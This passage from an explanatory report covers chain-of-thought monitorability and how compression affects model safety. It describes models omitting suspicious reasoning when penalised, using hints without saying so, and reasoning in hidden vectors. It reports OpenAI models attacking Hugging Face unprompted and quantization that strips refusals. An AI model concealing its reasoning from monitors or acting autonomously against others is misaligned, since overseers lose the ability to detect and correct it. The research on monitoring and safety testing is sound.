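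OpenAI found that a smaller model reasoning for longer could often match a larger one reasoning briefly. The smaller model was easier to monitor but used more compute per answer. OpenAI calls this extra compute a "monitorability tax". It gives no overall figure for the tax, so the numbers in this table are invented, assuming two operations per parameter for each token.

| Model | Tokens written | Operations | Problems solved | Monitorability |
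|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large (80 billion parameters) | 1,000 | 160 trillion | 70% | 0.50 |
| Large, reasoning for longer | 1,500 | 240 trillion | 73% | 0.55 |
| Small (20 billion parameters) | 6,000 | 240 trillion | 70% | 0.70 |

A company that replaces the large model in the first row with the small one solves as many problems but pays for 50% more compute. If it spent the same amount on running the large model for longer, it would gain three percentage points of capability. OpenAI uses "monitorability tax" for both the extra compute and the lost capability, and the two measures can make the same choice look very different.

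Users also wait longer. If the large model writes 50 tokens a second and the small one 100, the first row takes 20 seconds and the last takes a minute. OpenAI left waiting time out of its analysis.

The team trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend, so the relationship is uncertain. The capability tests covered mathematics, science and coding, the same subjects as the reinforcement learning, so a small model might fall further behind on unfamiliar work. The exchange is also possible only when the large model is running well below its limit. A company that needs its best model at full effort has no smaller model that can do the job.

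### Shorter reasoning and safety

Keeping a model's reasoning readable takes extra text, which most developers are trying to cut. Customers pay for reasoning tokens and wait for them, so researchers have invented many ways to shorten a chain of thought. They usually check only whether the answers are still correct.

In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared models whose written reasoning had been shortened with the original models to see what else changed. The originals had between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. The tests included 400 harmful requests, questions that could not be answered from the accompanying text, and general knowledge questions in 29 languages. The researchers also measured how much of a harmful multi-step task the more capable models completed.

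The widest comparison used Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. L1 trains a model to keep to a given length, TokenSkip leaves out some of the reasoning tokens, and "Be concise" is an instruction at the start of the prompt. All figures are percentages.

| Version | Safe responses to harmful requests | Harmful tasks completed | Recognised unanswerable questions | Accuracy in 29 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.8 | 55.5 | 75.8 | 65.9 |
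| L1 (exact length) | 58.8 | 61.7 | 79.0 | 68.2 |
| "Be concise" | 63.0 | 52.0 | 73.4 | 69.0 |
| TokenSkip | 65.3 | 54.3 | 75.0 | 60.3 |
| Zeng and colleagues' method | 65.0 | 55.4 | 75.0 | 65.6 |

L1 made the model less safe on both safety tests but improved its results on the other two tests. With 400 requests, the standard error of a difference between two versions is about 3 points if their answers are treated as independent. L1's 10-point loss is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the smaller losses from the last two methods could be. L1 affected a 1.5-billion-parameter model differently, so a developer can't predict the damage from the method alone. That model's safety barely changed, but the share of unanswerable questions it recognised fell from 51.0% to 34.6%.

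Shorter text also can't explain all of the drop in safety. When Qwen3-8B was told to be concise, it wrote 29% *more* in response to the harmful requests and still became less safe. Zeng and colleagues suggest that some methods overwrite earlier safety training, and that cutting the reasoning may also remove the part where a model considers whether a request is harmful. They did not test either explanation.

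They also propose a combined score:

E = (new accuracy / old accuracy)² × √(old length / new length)

An E score above 1 means that the saving outweighs the loss. For a shortened version of the 32-billion-parameter QwQ, safe responses fell from 64.2% to 54.2% while the text shrank by half, which gives a score of about 1.02. By this formula, a model that produces many more harmful answers counts as a slight improvement, so the raw scores are a better guide to safety.

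Their own method trains a model on pairs of answers in which people or raters preferred the shorter one. It shortened the model's reasoning by 19.3% on two sets of mathematics problems with no loss of accuracy, though the model wrote slightly more on two harder sets. The method improved safety on two other models, so shortening need not make a model less safe. But Zeng and colleagues did not measure whether the shorter reasoning was as easy to monitor, and OpenAI's results suggest it often wouldn't be.

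### How training changes the text

If a developer penalises suspicious passages in a model's reasoning to make it safer, the model may learn to leave those passages out without changing its behaviour. Xiong and colleagues cite several studies in which rewarding a model for satisfying a monitor made the model harder to monitor. OpenAI has a rule that graders don't see the chain of thought.

Training can also change a model's written reasoning when nobody grades that reasoning. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model earns a reward when a program confirms its answer is correct. Xiong and colleagues trained two small models this way, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, on mathematics, coding, science, instruction-following and mixtures of these. They measured monitorability throughout, mostly by planting hints in questions.

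Most of the improvement came in the first 300 training steps, when the score, averaged over both models, rose by 0.06 to 0.17, depending on the subject. Over the next 500 steps, the change ranged from −0.04 for mathematics to 0.09 for the full mixture. OpenAI found that monitorability also rose at first and then changed little in two of its frontier training runs.

The models did not consistently become easier to monitor as they became more capable. As the 1.5-billion-parameter model got better at mathematics, its mathematical reasoning became easier to monitor, but in other subjects the relationship was often negative. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the relationship was negative in mathematics and positive in coding. Training data mattered more. Adding 600 steps of instruction-following training after mixed training raised the larger model's best monitorability score from 0.542 to 0.639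 and the smaller one's from 0.420 to 0.566.

Some of these gains may be less useful than they look. They coincided with more attention to the prompt, while attention from the answer to the reasoning tended to fall. Since most of the tests put a hint in the prompt, a model that attends more to its prompt might mention the hint more often without relying more on its written reasoning. The test that changes the reasoning's conclusion agreed well with the main score for the larger model but less consistently for the smaller one.

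Xiong and colleagues also found that allowing longer responses during training lowered monitorability. When they raised the limit from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens, the smaller model's average score fell from 0.36 to 0.29. OpenAI varied how long finished models reasoned, so the two findings don't conflict. The lower score suggests that allowing longer responses in training is not a reliable way to get longer, readable reasoning, though the experiment used one small model and only mathematics data.

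More troubling, both models were harder to monitor on harder problems. Xiong and colleagues suspect that when a model can't derive an answer, it uses the hint without saying so. People are likely to want monitoring most on difficult tasks, because they can't easily check those answers themselves.

### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

Developers can also let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which researchers call latent reasoning. The model feeds internal lists of numbers back into itself instead of converting every intermediate result into a token. A list of 2,048 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, can carry up to 32,768 bits of information, while a token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17.

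The company Pathway built a latent-reasoning system with only 150 million parameters, which Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026), in *BDH-CQ*, describe. They tested it on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. BDH-CQ first reads the examples and stores what they have in common in a memory, S. It then updates a workspace, H, several times:

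H₍ᵣ₊₁₎ = F(H₍ᵣ₎, S)

Only the final H becomes a grid. An observer could record every version of H but would see lists of numbers.

Pathway reports that BDH-CQ solved 118 of 400 public puzzles (29.5%), with two attempts at each. The company puts the cost at $0.0007 per puzzle, based on 0.85 seconds of a graphics processor that rents for $3 an hour. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, at its low setting, scored 34.2% at about $0.008 per puzzle after a price cut, roughly 11 times the cost of Pathway's system.

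That comparison favors BDH-CQ because it sets Pathway's estimated hardware cost against a retail price, and a system trained on ARC-style puzzles against a general-purpose model. The outside auditors who reproduced the score also co-wrote the paper, and Pathway keeps the design details secret. Frontier models do far better on these puzzles. According to TechRadar's *Tiny 150M AI model runs 11X cheaper than ChatGPT*, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro score 97 to 98% at around $0.50 to $0.60 each.

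BDH-CQ produces no reasoning text, so Engdahl and colleagues had to study it by varying the puzzles. It could sort up to five coloured bars by height almost perfectly, but with eight bars it got only 1 of 24 outputs right. In a separate run, it got none of 24 right when the examples had at most four bars, and 13 of 24 when one example had eight. The tests show where the system fails and that better examples help, but not what goes wrong inside it.

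Larger models can use a partial version of the same idea. In a looped transformer, some of the layers run several times before the model writes a token. If 20 of a model's 60 layers run four times, each token gets 120 layers of calculation instead of 60, with no additional written reasoning. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90% less compute. A developer who rejects the design to keep reasoning readable would then need 2 to 10 times the compute. If that held for training frontier models, the delay formula used earlier would give a delay of about 5 to 17 months. Companies also have another motive to hide reasoning, because doing so makes it harder for competitors to copy a model through distillation.

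### Lower monitorability in OpenAI's newer models

OpenAI used looping in part of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* explains that the change lets the model think for longer before each token of its chain of thought. Astra still writes its reasoning, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had limited the looping to keep it legible. Several critics told Kahn that they worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies might take looping further.

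OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card calls the decrease "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI had earlier found that its models struggled to control what they wrote in their chains of thought, and had thought such control unlikely to be a major risk at the time. Astra has more control over its chain of thought than Sol. Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) points out that Pachocki had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to report on monitorability. OpenAI did publish the decline.

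OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. If those flags depend partly on the chain of thought, lower monitorability could have reduced their number. A monitor that caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and 40% of Astra's would flag Astra half as often even if both models behaved equally badly. Astra also did better on OpenAI's other alignment tests, so lower monitorability is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

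In November, Pachocki and others at OpenAI looked for causes in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). They measured monitorability indirectly, by testing how well a model reasons without a chain of thought and how well it can control the text when it writes one. Better pre-training and some architecture changes improved reasoning without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control over the text. The team expects monitoring to get harder as models become more capable.

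Both measures are imperfect. Inc. Russia reports that in some of the tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at avoiding monitors. But the decline does not seem to be confined to GPT-6 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the later GPT-6.2 Astra was harder to monitor in some tests than GPT-6 Astra. He expects chain-of-thought monitoring to have little value soon where it matters most, though he accepts that monitors can still catch some sabotage when they see both reasoning and actions.

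### Whether readable reasoning is worth paying for

The best practical argument for keeping reasoning readable comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face without human direction. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways investigators could work out what had happened. Records of the models' actions would have shown what they did but revealed much less about why.

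The argument against relying on chain-of-thought monitoring is that a harmless-looking chain of thought is weak evidence of harmless behaviour, and becomes weaker as models do more without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI itself now calls for auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought. A safety case that relies on the monitor finding nothing may fail without anyone noticing, because a model that leaves out its harmful reasoning can produce the same text as a model that has none.

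For this reason, monitoring shouldn't count as proof of safety, but it is still worth doing. If a model writes that it plans to cheat, that is useful evidence even if many other models would have left the plan out. OpenAI has also released much of its test data and code, so other developers can check whether a new design or training method makes monitoring harder before they adopt it.

A company can also limit the tax by using a more monitorable model only for high-stakes tasks. If those make up 5% of its tasks and the model needs 50% more compute for them, the company's total bill rises by only 2.5%, assuming that all tasks otherwise cost about the same. But this works only for tasks that a smaller model can do. For the hardest tasks, a company may have to choose between leaving them undone and using a model whose reasoning it can't read well.

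## Shrinking a finished model

People usually shrink a model to save memory, time or money, though OpenAI found that smaller models can also be easier to monitor. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 GB at the usual 16 bits per weight, which is too much for most phones. Quantization, pruning and distillation all reduce what it costs to run. People who compress a model normally check that it still answers questions well, but fewer check that it still refuses to help with a crime. Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how much this second check matters.

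### Quantization, pruning and distillation

Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits. Four bits can represent 16 values, so a simple method divides the range of a group of weights into 15 equal steps and rounds each weight to the nearest of the 16 levels. Suppose a group contains the weights −0.70, −0.11, 0.02 and 0.80. The range is 1.50 and each step is 0.10, so the levels are −0.70, −0.60 and so on up to 0.80.

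| Original weight | Stored code | Weight after rounding | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.70 | 0 | −0.70 | 0 |
| −0.11 | 6 | −0.10 | +0.01 |
| 0.02 | 7 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| 0.80 | 15 | 0.80 | 0 |

The file needs only the codes, the step size and the lowest level. If 64 weights share one step size and one lowest level, each stored in 16 bits, the total is 4 + 32/64 = 4.5 bits per weight. One unusually large weight makes the rounding coarser for its whole group. If the last weight were 3.80, each step would be 0.30, and −0.11 and 0.02 would both be rounded to −0.10.

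GPTQ and AWQ are two popular methods meant to limit the damage. Both run the model on sample text, called calibration data. GPTQ adjusts other weights to compensate for each rounding error, while AWQ protects the weights that matter most on that text. People who run models on their own computers often use GGUF files instead. These come in several levels of precision, from Q8_0 (about 8 bits per weight) down to Q2_K (2 to 3 bits).

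Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero. The simplest version removes the weights closest to zero. Wanda, another method, multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input and removes the weights with the lowest products. A weight of 0.1 with inputs of around 20 scores 2, so it is more likely to be kept than a weight of 0.5 with inputs of around 1, which scores 0.5. Unlike OpenAI's sparse transformers, a pruned model is trained with all its weights before some of them, usually about half, are removed.

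Distillation trains a small "student" model to copy the probabilities that a larger "teacher" gives to each possible next token. If the teacher gives token i a probability of pᵢ and the student gives it qᵢ, training minimises

Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ),

which is zero when the two agree. If the teacher gives "cat" 70% and "dog" 25%, the student learns that "dog" was also a reasonable choice, which the original text would not have told it.

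von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UNICOMP*, measured the savings for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. These are some of their results:

| Version | File size | Response time | Time to compress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.0 GB | 955 ms | – |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 5.4 GB | 730 ms | 10 minutes |
| Wanda, any half of the weights | 15.0 GB | 938 ms | 41 seconds |
| Wanda, two of every four weights | 15.0 GB | 588 ms | 41 seconds |
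| Minitron-Depth (distillation) | 8.5 GB | 548 ms | 140 hours (estimated) |

Pruning did not shrink the file, because a zero takes up as much space as any other number in an ordinary model file. It saved time only when the zeros followed a regular pattern that the graphics processor could use. Distillation produced the fastest model but needed 20,480 GB of graphics memory, the equivalent of 256 processors with 80 GB each. Quantization is the obvious choice for someone with one computer and a few hours.

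### Two studies that seem to disagree

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, June 2026) tested 51 combinations of model and format, using six models with at most about 7 billion parameters. Each combination received harmful requests as well as ordinary tasks such as summarising and answering questions. Kadadekar counted a combination as a "hidden danger" if its quality score fell by no more than 2 points while its refusal rate fell by at least 10.

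Nine combinations met that definition, and seven of them used GPTQ or AWQ at 4 bits. The worst was Llama-3.2-1B under GPTQ, whose refusal rate fell by 68 points while its quality score rose by 8.5. Quality did not reliably predict safety, because across formats the two rose and fell together in some models and moved in opposite directions in others.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (August 2026) concluded in *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (small language models) that quantization largely preserves a model's trustworthiness. They tested two of the same Llama models with the same two methods. The table gives the change from the original model in percentage points.

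| Model and method | Refusal rate (Kadadekar) | Average trustworthiness (Lin and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, AWQ | −61.8 | −0.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | −68.2 | −2.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ | −22.7 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GPTQ | −20.9 | +3.4 |

Much of the disagreement comes from what the two studies measured. Lin and colleagues used TrustLLM, a large test collection, and averaged four of its categories (ethics, privacy, robustness and fairness). For Llama-3.2-1B under GPTQ, the average fell from 66.1% to 63.7%. The ethics tests cover moral judgment, and the robustness tests cover handling of noisy or unfamiliar input. Lin and colleagues left out TrustLLM's safety category, which covers refusals and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training), so a model could keep its full score in their study even if it stopped refusing harmful requests.

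Averaging can also hide large changes in the four categories. When Lin and colleagues pruned Llama-3.1-8B with Wanda, removing two of every four weights, its ethics score fell from 81.3% to 59.6% and its robustness score from 71.6% to 47.3%. But its fairness score doubled, from 36.0% to 72.0%, so the average fell by only about 4 points.

Von Rad and colleagues included the safety category in UniComp, and their results support this explanation. Under GPTQ, Llama-3.1-8B kept 99.9% of its score on knowledge tests, 99.3% on ethics and 97.2% on robustness, but only 84.4% on safety. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B kept 99.1% on knowledge and 86.8% on safety. Across 17 pairings of model and method, the share of performance a model kept had almost no relationship with the share of safety it kept (rank correlation −0.04). Ethics and robustness, two of the four categories that Lin and colleagues averaged, did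 closely track performance.

Still, the choice of tests can't fully explain why results differ. Kadadekar found that GPTQ and AWQ both made Qwen2.5-1.5B less safe and reduced its quality so much that an ordinary test would catch it. Lin and colleagues found that the same model's average score fell by less than 2 points under either method. A badly damaged model would be unlikely to do that well on tests of ethics and robustness, so the two teams' compressed files were probably quite different.

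Calibration data may be one reason. Lin and colleagues calibrated on WikiText, which consists of encyclopedia articles, while Kadadekar doesn't say what text was used. A method that preserves the model's behaviour on the calibration text may not preserve refusals if that text contains no harmful requests. However, von Rad and colleagues found that calibrating on mathematics and science questions greatly improved the reasoning of pruned models but made no significant difference to quantized ones. A conversion can also fail outright. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, discarded a GPTQ version of Qwen2.5-3B because its loss had risen by more than 9, while the loss of other 4-bit versions of that model rose by at most 0.27.

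Kadadekar's largest figures also need some caution. The quality of Llama-3.2-1B rose by more than 8 points under both methods, which is odd because rounding should not make a model better. The study ran GGUF, GPTQ and AWQ files in different software, and a difference in how the programs presented prompts might have affected both quality and refusals.

The 68-point fall presumably comes from a keyword check that Kadadekar also used, because the language model that served as the main judge recorded a change of at most 51 points for any GPTQ version and 57 for any AWQ version. The keyword check once differed from the judge by 65 points. A loss of 51 points would still be alarming. By the judge's labels, one of the nine hidden dangers, in the Q3_K_S format, would miss the 10-point threshold. A second language model agreed with the judge on 89.9% of 11,470 labels, but no person checked the labels.

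Neither study provides much evidence about frontier models, since the largest model in either had about 8 billion parameters. Kadadekar is also an independent researcher working alone, and no other team has yet reproduced the most dramatic results.

### Milder formats and changes in both directions

In Kadadekar's study, none of the versions in the more precise GGUF formats (Q8_0, Q6_K and Q5_K_M) was a hidden danger, and the refusal rate measured by the judge never changed by more than 2.7 points. The largest change was the same for Q4_K_M, but Kadadekar rejected one of its six versions after further safety checks. The hidden dangers appeared at Q3_K_S and Q2_K. Someone with enough memory therefore has good reason to use 5 or 6 bits per weight.

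The number of bits is an imperfect guide to how quantization changes a model's refusals. Kaya compared versions of three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, having registered the main tests in advance. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts at full precision and 34.8% after ordinary 4-bit rounding, so quantization made it refuse more. It also more often refused harmless requests written like jailbreaks, so it had not become better at recognising danger.

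Qwen2.5-3B changed in the other direction. Kaya forced the model to start its reply with the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, then measured how often it went on to give harmful content. The rate rose from 18.0% to 24.2%, as counted by an automated judge. Without the forced opening, the rate did not change significantly.

Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have had these effects. Shuffling the rounding errors among the weights, or replacing them with random noise of the same size, changed behaviour by a few points in either direction but close to zero on average. Applying half of the real errors to Llama reduced its compliance by 5.8 points, a bit more than half the full effect, and reversing their signs reversed the effect. The pattern of errors therefore matters, which could explain why different 4-bit versions of one model behave differently. Q4_K_M,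 for example, changed neither Llama nor Qwen2.5-3B, although another format with 5 bits per weight did change Qwen.

In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) found even less change. They gave 313 harmful prompts to six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, at full precision, 8 bits and 4 bits. The share of harmful answers never changed by more than 3 percentage points. By contrast, *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) reports that the same type of 4-bit rounding systematically weakened refusals across several model families.

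Prosvirnin and colleagues also looked for damage that did not yet show in the answers. Before a model begins to reply, their method reads out words that its layers are close to expressing and counts those related to danger. They use AUC, the measure from the pneumonia study, to score how well this count separates harmful prompts from harmless ones that sound alarming. The AUC hardly changed at 8 bits, but at 4 bits it fell from about 0.90 to 0.85 in the smallest Qwen model. In three of the Qwen models, words about complying also became more common on harmful prompts relative to harmless ones, even though the models refused slightly more often. This may be an early sign of weakness, but the method shows only a correlation, and nobody has established that these models are easier to attack.

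### Pruned and distilled models

Lin and colleagues found pruning more harmful than quantization. Pruning lowered the average score of Google's Gemma-1.1-7B from 64.0% to between 53.9% and 61.4%, depending on the method and the pattern of zeros. The patterns that make a model run faster generally did the most damage. They advise against pruning for anyone who wants a trustworthy small model, because scattered zeros save almost nothing and regular patterns lower scores too much.

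*Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (Rath and Maliakkal, May 2026) gives another reason for caution. The study asked three models 12,148 questions that the accompanying text did not answer. For example, if a passage mentions a young man and an old man and the question is which one is forgetful, the right answer is that nobody can tell. The study counted how often each model chose the stereotyped answer instead.

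After the pruning method Wanda removed half of Mistral-7B's weights, the model's perplexity (e raised to the power of the average prediction loss) rose by only 3.5%, from 4.37 to 4.52. But its share of stereotyped answers rose from 28.2% to 51.9%. Choosing among the three answers at random would give 33.3%. The pruned model also chose the stereotype at least once on 41% of the questions where the original model had never chosen it in five attempts.

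Rath and Maliakkal conclude that the pruning methods that best preserve fluent language are the most dangerous, because they hide the damage to everything else. Their evidence is mixed. The one clear case of hidden damage is Mistral with half its weights removed by Wanda. At the same level of pruning, Wanda left the share of stereotyped answers almost unchanged in the other two models. For one of them, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, removing the smallest weights was much worse than Wanda on both bias and perplexity. All three models became much more biased when Wanda removed 70% of the weights, but perplexity also rose by 63% to 657%, which would have alerted anyone who measured it.

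Pruning can also make a model look safe by leaving it unable to do much. In the UniComp tests, Llama-3.1-8B kept its full safety score after Wanda pruning removed half its weights, but its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 76.8% to 19.5%. Qwen2.5-7B kept far more of its mathematics accuracy but lost almost a quarter of its safety score.

The results for distillation depend on where the student model comes from. Lin and colleagues took an existing 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained it further with a 7-billion-parameter one as its teacher. All four of its trustworthiness scores rose, raising the average from 54.9% to 56.5%. They did not train the same student on the same data without a teacher, so the data may account for part of the gain.

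The student models in UniComp were cut-down copies of their teachers, and they didn't keep all of their teachers' strengths. The two made from Llama-3.1-8B kept 84 to 86% of its safety score and 62 to 70% of its privacy score. One made from Qwen2.5-7B kept 72% of its teacher's safety score, but its fairness score was 24% higher.

### Compressed models and small models trained from scratch

When memory is limited, a developer can use a small model at full precision or a larger one at low precision. Qwen2.5-0.5B needs about 1 GB for its 500 million weights at 16 bits each. Qwen2.5-1.5B has three times as many weights but needs only about 0.75 GB at 4 bits each. Lin and colleagues estimate that the larger model often takes about 1.2 to 1.5 times as long per token on a consumer graphics card.

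| Model | Ethics | Privacy | Robustness | Fairness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobiLlama-500M | 55.8 | 32.3 | 48.0 | 45.7 | 45.5 |
| H2O-Danube3-500M | 61.9 | 29.0 | 56.9 | 43.3 | 47.8 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 65.7 | 27.6 | 62.4 | 49.0 | 51.2 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 51.5 | 48.6 | 60.2 | 47.5 | 51.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 4 bits (GPTQ) | 78.6 | 40.4 | 67.3 | 69.1 | 63.9 |

The compressed model beat all four small ones on ethics, robustness and fairness, and lost to one of them on privacy. This is good evidence that, for a fixed amount of memory, more weights at lower precision can be better than fewer weights at higher precision. The pattern does not continue with larger Qwen models, so a bigger starting model is not automatically more trustworthy by this measure. The 4-bit GPTQ versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B averaged only 56.0% and 55.3%, because their fairness scores were 30% and 29%,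 about the same as before compression.

The comparison also doesn't cover refusals or establish how well small models do at particular jobs, where a lack of factual knowledge is often the main difficulty.

### Keeping refusals intact

Several teams have tried to protect safety during compression, with small reported drawbacks. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, studied a model's working memory instead of its weights. This memory holds the keys and values that a transformer's attention blocks computed for every earlier token. It can take up more and more space in long conversations, so companies round its numbers to fewer bits as well.

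The team tested 11 models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. When its weights were stored at 4 bits, Mistral-7B answered 15.2% of the harmful requests it had previously refused, while its perplexity rose by only 3%. Qwen2.5-7B lost 90% of its refusals at 4 bits and had already begun to fail at 6 bits, but its perplexity had risen sharply by then, so an ordinary test would have revealed the problem. Gemma-2-9B stayed safe down to 3 bits. No single setting saved substantial memory and kept every model safe.

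Xu and colleagues trace some of these failures to the problem in the rounding example, where one large number made the step coarse for all the others. If the numbers that carry a refusal are small and share a scale with a few very large ones, rounding wipes them out. In that case, giving each position in the list its own scale solves the problem. But if the refusal depends on the large numbers, separate scales hardly help, and it is better to leave the most sensitive layer at 16 bits.

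To find out which repair a model needs, the team calculates

1 − (refusals lost with separate scales / refusals lost with a shared scale)

at the most sensitive layer. If a shared scale loses 40% of refusals and separate scales lose 4%, the result is 0.9, and finer scales should work. A result below 0.3 means leaving the layer unrounded. Some models spread their refusals over so many layers that they need both. The whole procedure takes about 35 minutes on one graphics processor. It restored up to 97% of the lost refusals, slowed the model by less than 1% and typically used up to 7% more memory. The figure of 97% is the best case, not the average.

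Other methods make the repair during compression. *Q-realign* (2026) deals with models that have lost some of their safety training through further training for a special purpose. It chooses the rounding so that harmful and harmless requests again look different inside the model. This took less than 40 minutes on a consumer graphics card for a model with 7 billion parameters. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) adds a safety goal to the preparation for rounding and claims negligible overhead, even with both weights and activations at 4 bits. These results come from the methods' own developers. Kadadekar sensibly argues that such repairs also need direct tests of refusal, since good quality scores hid the original problem.

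### What to test again after compression

Compression, like shortened reasoning, can affect a model's safety without changing its accuracy. Anyone who compresses a model should therefore test the original and the compressed version on the same prompts, in the same software and with the settings users will have, including any rounding of the working memory. The prompts should include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks and harmless requests that sound dangerous. Without the harmless requests, a model that has started refusing everything would look safer.

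Some capabilities, like bias, need their own tests. In the UniComp tests, Llama-3.1-8B compressed with GPTQ kept nearly all its knowledge, but only 81% of its original score on hard reasoning and 90% of its original score on multilingual and cultural questions. A test of general knowledge alone would have missed both losses.

The relevant result is the change in the overall rate of harmful output. In Kaya's experiment, 8-bit versions with no significant change in that rate still got a different label on 3 to 10% of prompts, because a tiny disturbance can change a borderline answer in either direction. An 8-bit version is therefore a useful control. The test also needs enough prompts. With 400, Kaya's estimate of a 10-point change had a margin of about 4 points on either side, so a smaller test could easily miss a fall of 5 points. People should read some of the answers, since the automated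 judge found harmful content in 21% of Qwen2.5-3B's forced replies, while Kaya put the figure at 38% after reading a sample without knowing which version wrote each reply.

None of this takes much computing. Kadadekar used about 35 hours of graphics-processor time to generate the safety answers for all 51 combinations and another 15 to judge them, or roughly an hour for each combination. The rented processor cost $0.77 an hour, so each version cost less than a dollar to test. The harder problem is that the original developer often doesn't do the compressing. Third parties make many of the 4-bit copies that people download, sometimes with a single command, and the developer's published safety tests apply to a model that those users never run.

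## Small models in place of large ones

A company can start with a small model instead of compressing a large one, and pay for a large model only when the work is too hard for the small one. "Small" has no fixed meaning. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, calls a model with 276 billion parameters Inkling-Small because its larger model, Inkling, has 975 billion. Even the 4-bit version of Inkling-Small needs at least 180 GB of graphics memory, according to the company's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026). A more useful definition is a model that fits on a laptop or one consumer graphics card. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes such a model, with 26 billion parameters that take up about 13 GB at 4 bits each.

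All three Inkling models are mixtures of experts, which replace each ordinary MLP block with many separate sub-networks, called experts, and a small selector that picks a few of them for each token. Inkling-Small uses 6 of its 256 experts plus 2 that are always on, so only 12 billion of its parameters are active for each token. The total number of parameters determines how much memory a model needs, and the active number largely determines how much computing it does.

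Models that run on a laptop have improved quickly. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, a community article from May 2026, reports that the best open model a 128 GB MacBook Pro could run scored 10 on the Intelligence Index in May 2024 and 47 two years later. The index is a combined score from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The later model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, fits on the laptop only because many of its weights are stored in about 2 bits each. At that level of compression, other models have stopped refusing some requests they had refused before.

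### The case for substitution

An agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in steps, using tools such as databases or search engines. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from the chip maker NVIDIA, points out that most agents send every request to one large general-purpose model, although the requests are comparatively simple. An agent that handles refunds, for example, might need to find an order number in an email, look it up and fill in a form. The paper argues that small models should do such work and outlines a way to convert existing agents to use them.

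The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) adds that tools and data, rather than a lack of knowledge, often limit what agents can do. It recommends reserving large models for complex reasoning, very long documents and decisions that affect safety.

In *What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026*, Lasn (2026) ran three sizes of Google's Gemma 4 on a laptop. Without written reasoning, the smallest made all 14 tool calls correctly and extracted all 40 requested facts from text, but got only 5 of 8 database queries and 2 of 6 search patterns right. With written reasoning, it got all the queries right. But written reasoning also cut the largest version's score on short programming tasks from 10 out of 10 to 5 and increased its time from 51 seconds to 14 minutes. There were few checks of each kind, so the scores are only a rough guide.

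Privacy is a simpler argument for small models. PYMNTS's *Small AI Models Give Banks a Way to Keep Sensitive Data In-House* notes that a bank running a model on its own machines doesn't have to send customer data to a cloud company.

The savings from using a small model are less certain. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) compares two laptop-sized models that both score 20 on the Intelligence Index. Inkling 2 Mini cost $0.59 per task and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B cost $3.53. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, whose size is not public, scored 28 and cost $0.15 per task.

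A low price per token doesn't guarantee a cheap task. Inkling 2 Mini wrote about 152,000 tokens per task, which at $0.50 per million accounts for only 8 of the 59 cents each task cost. The rest must have gone on input, presumably because an agent rereads its files and earlier steps at every turn. People who run the model on their own computers don't pay for tokens, but they do pay for the machine and the electricity, and they have to wait for the output.

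Inkling 2 Mini also runs 12 of its 24 layers three times for each token. Critics of GPT-6 Astra worried about this kind of looping, so a small model isn't necessarily easy to monitor.

### Routing

A company doesn't have to use the same model for everything. A router is a program that looks at each request and decides which model should handle it. If the small model costs s per task, the large one costs l, and the router sends a share φ of tasks to the large one, the average cost is

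(1 − φ)s + φl.

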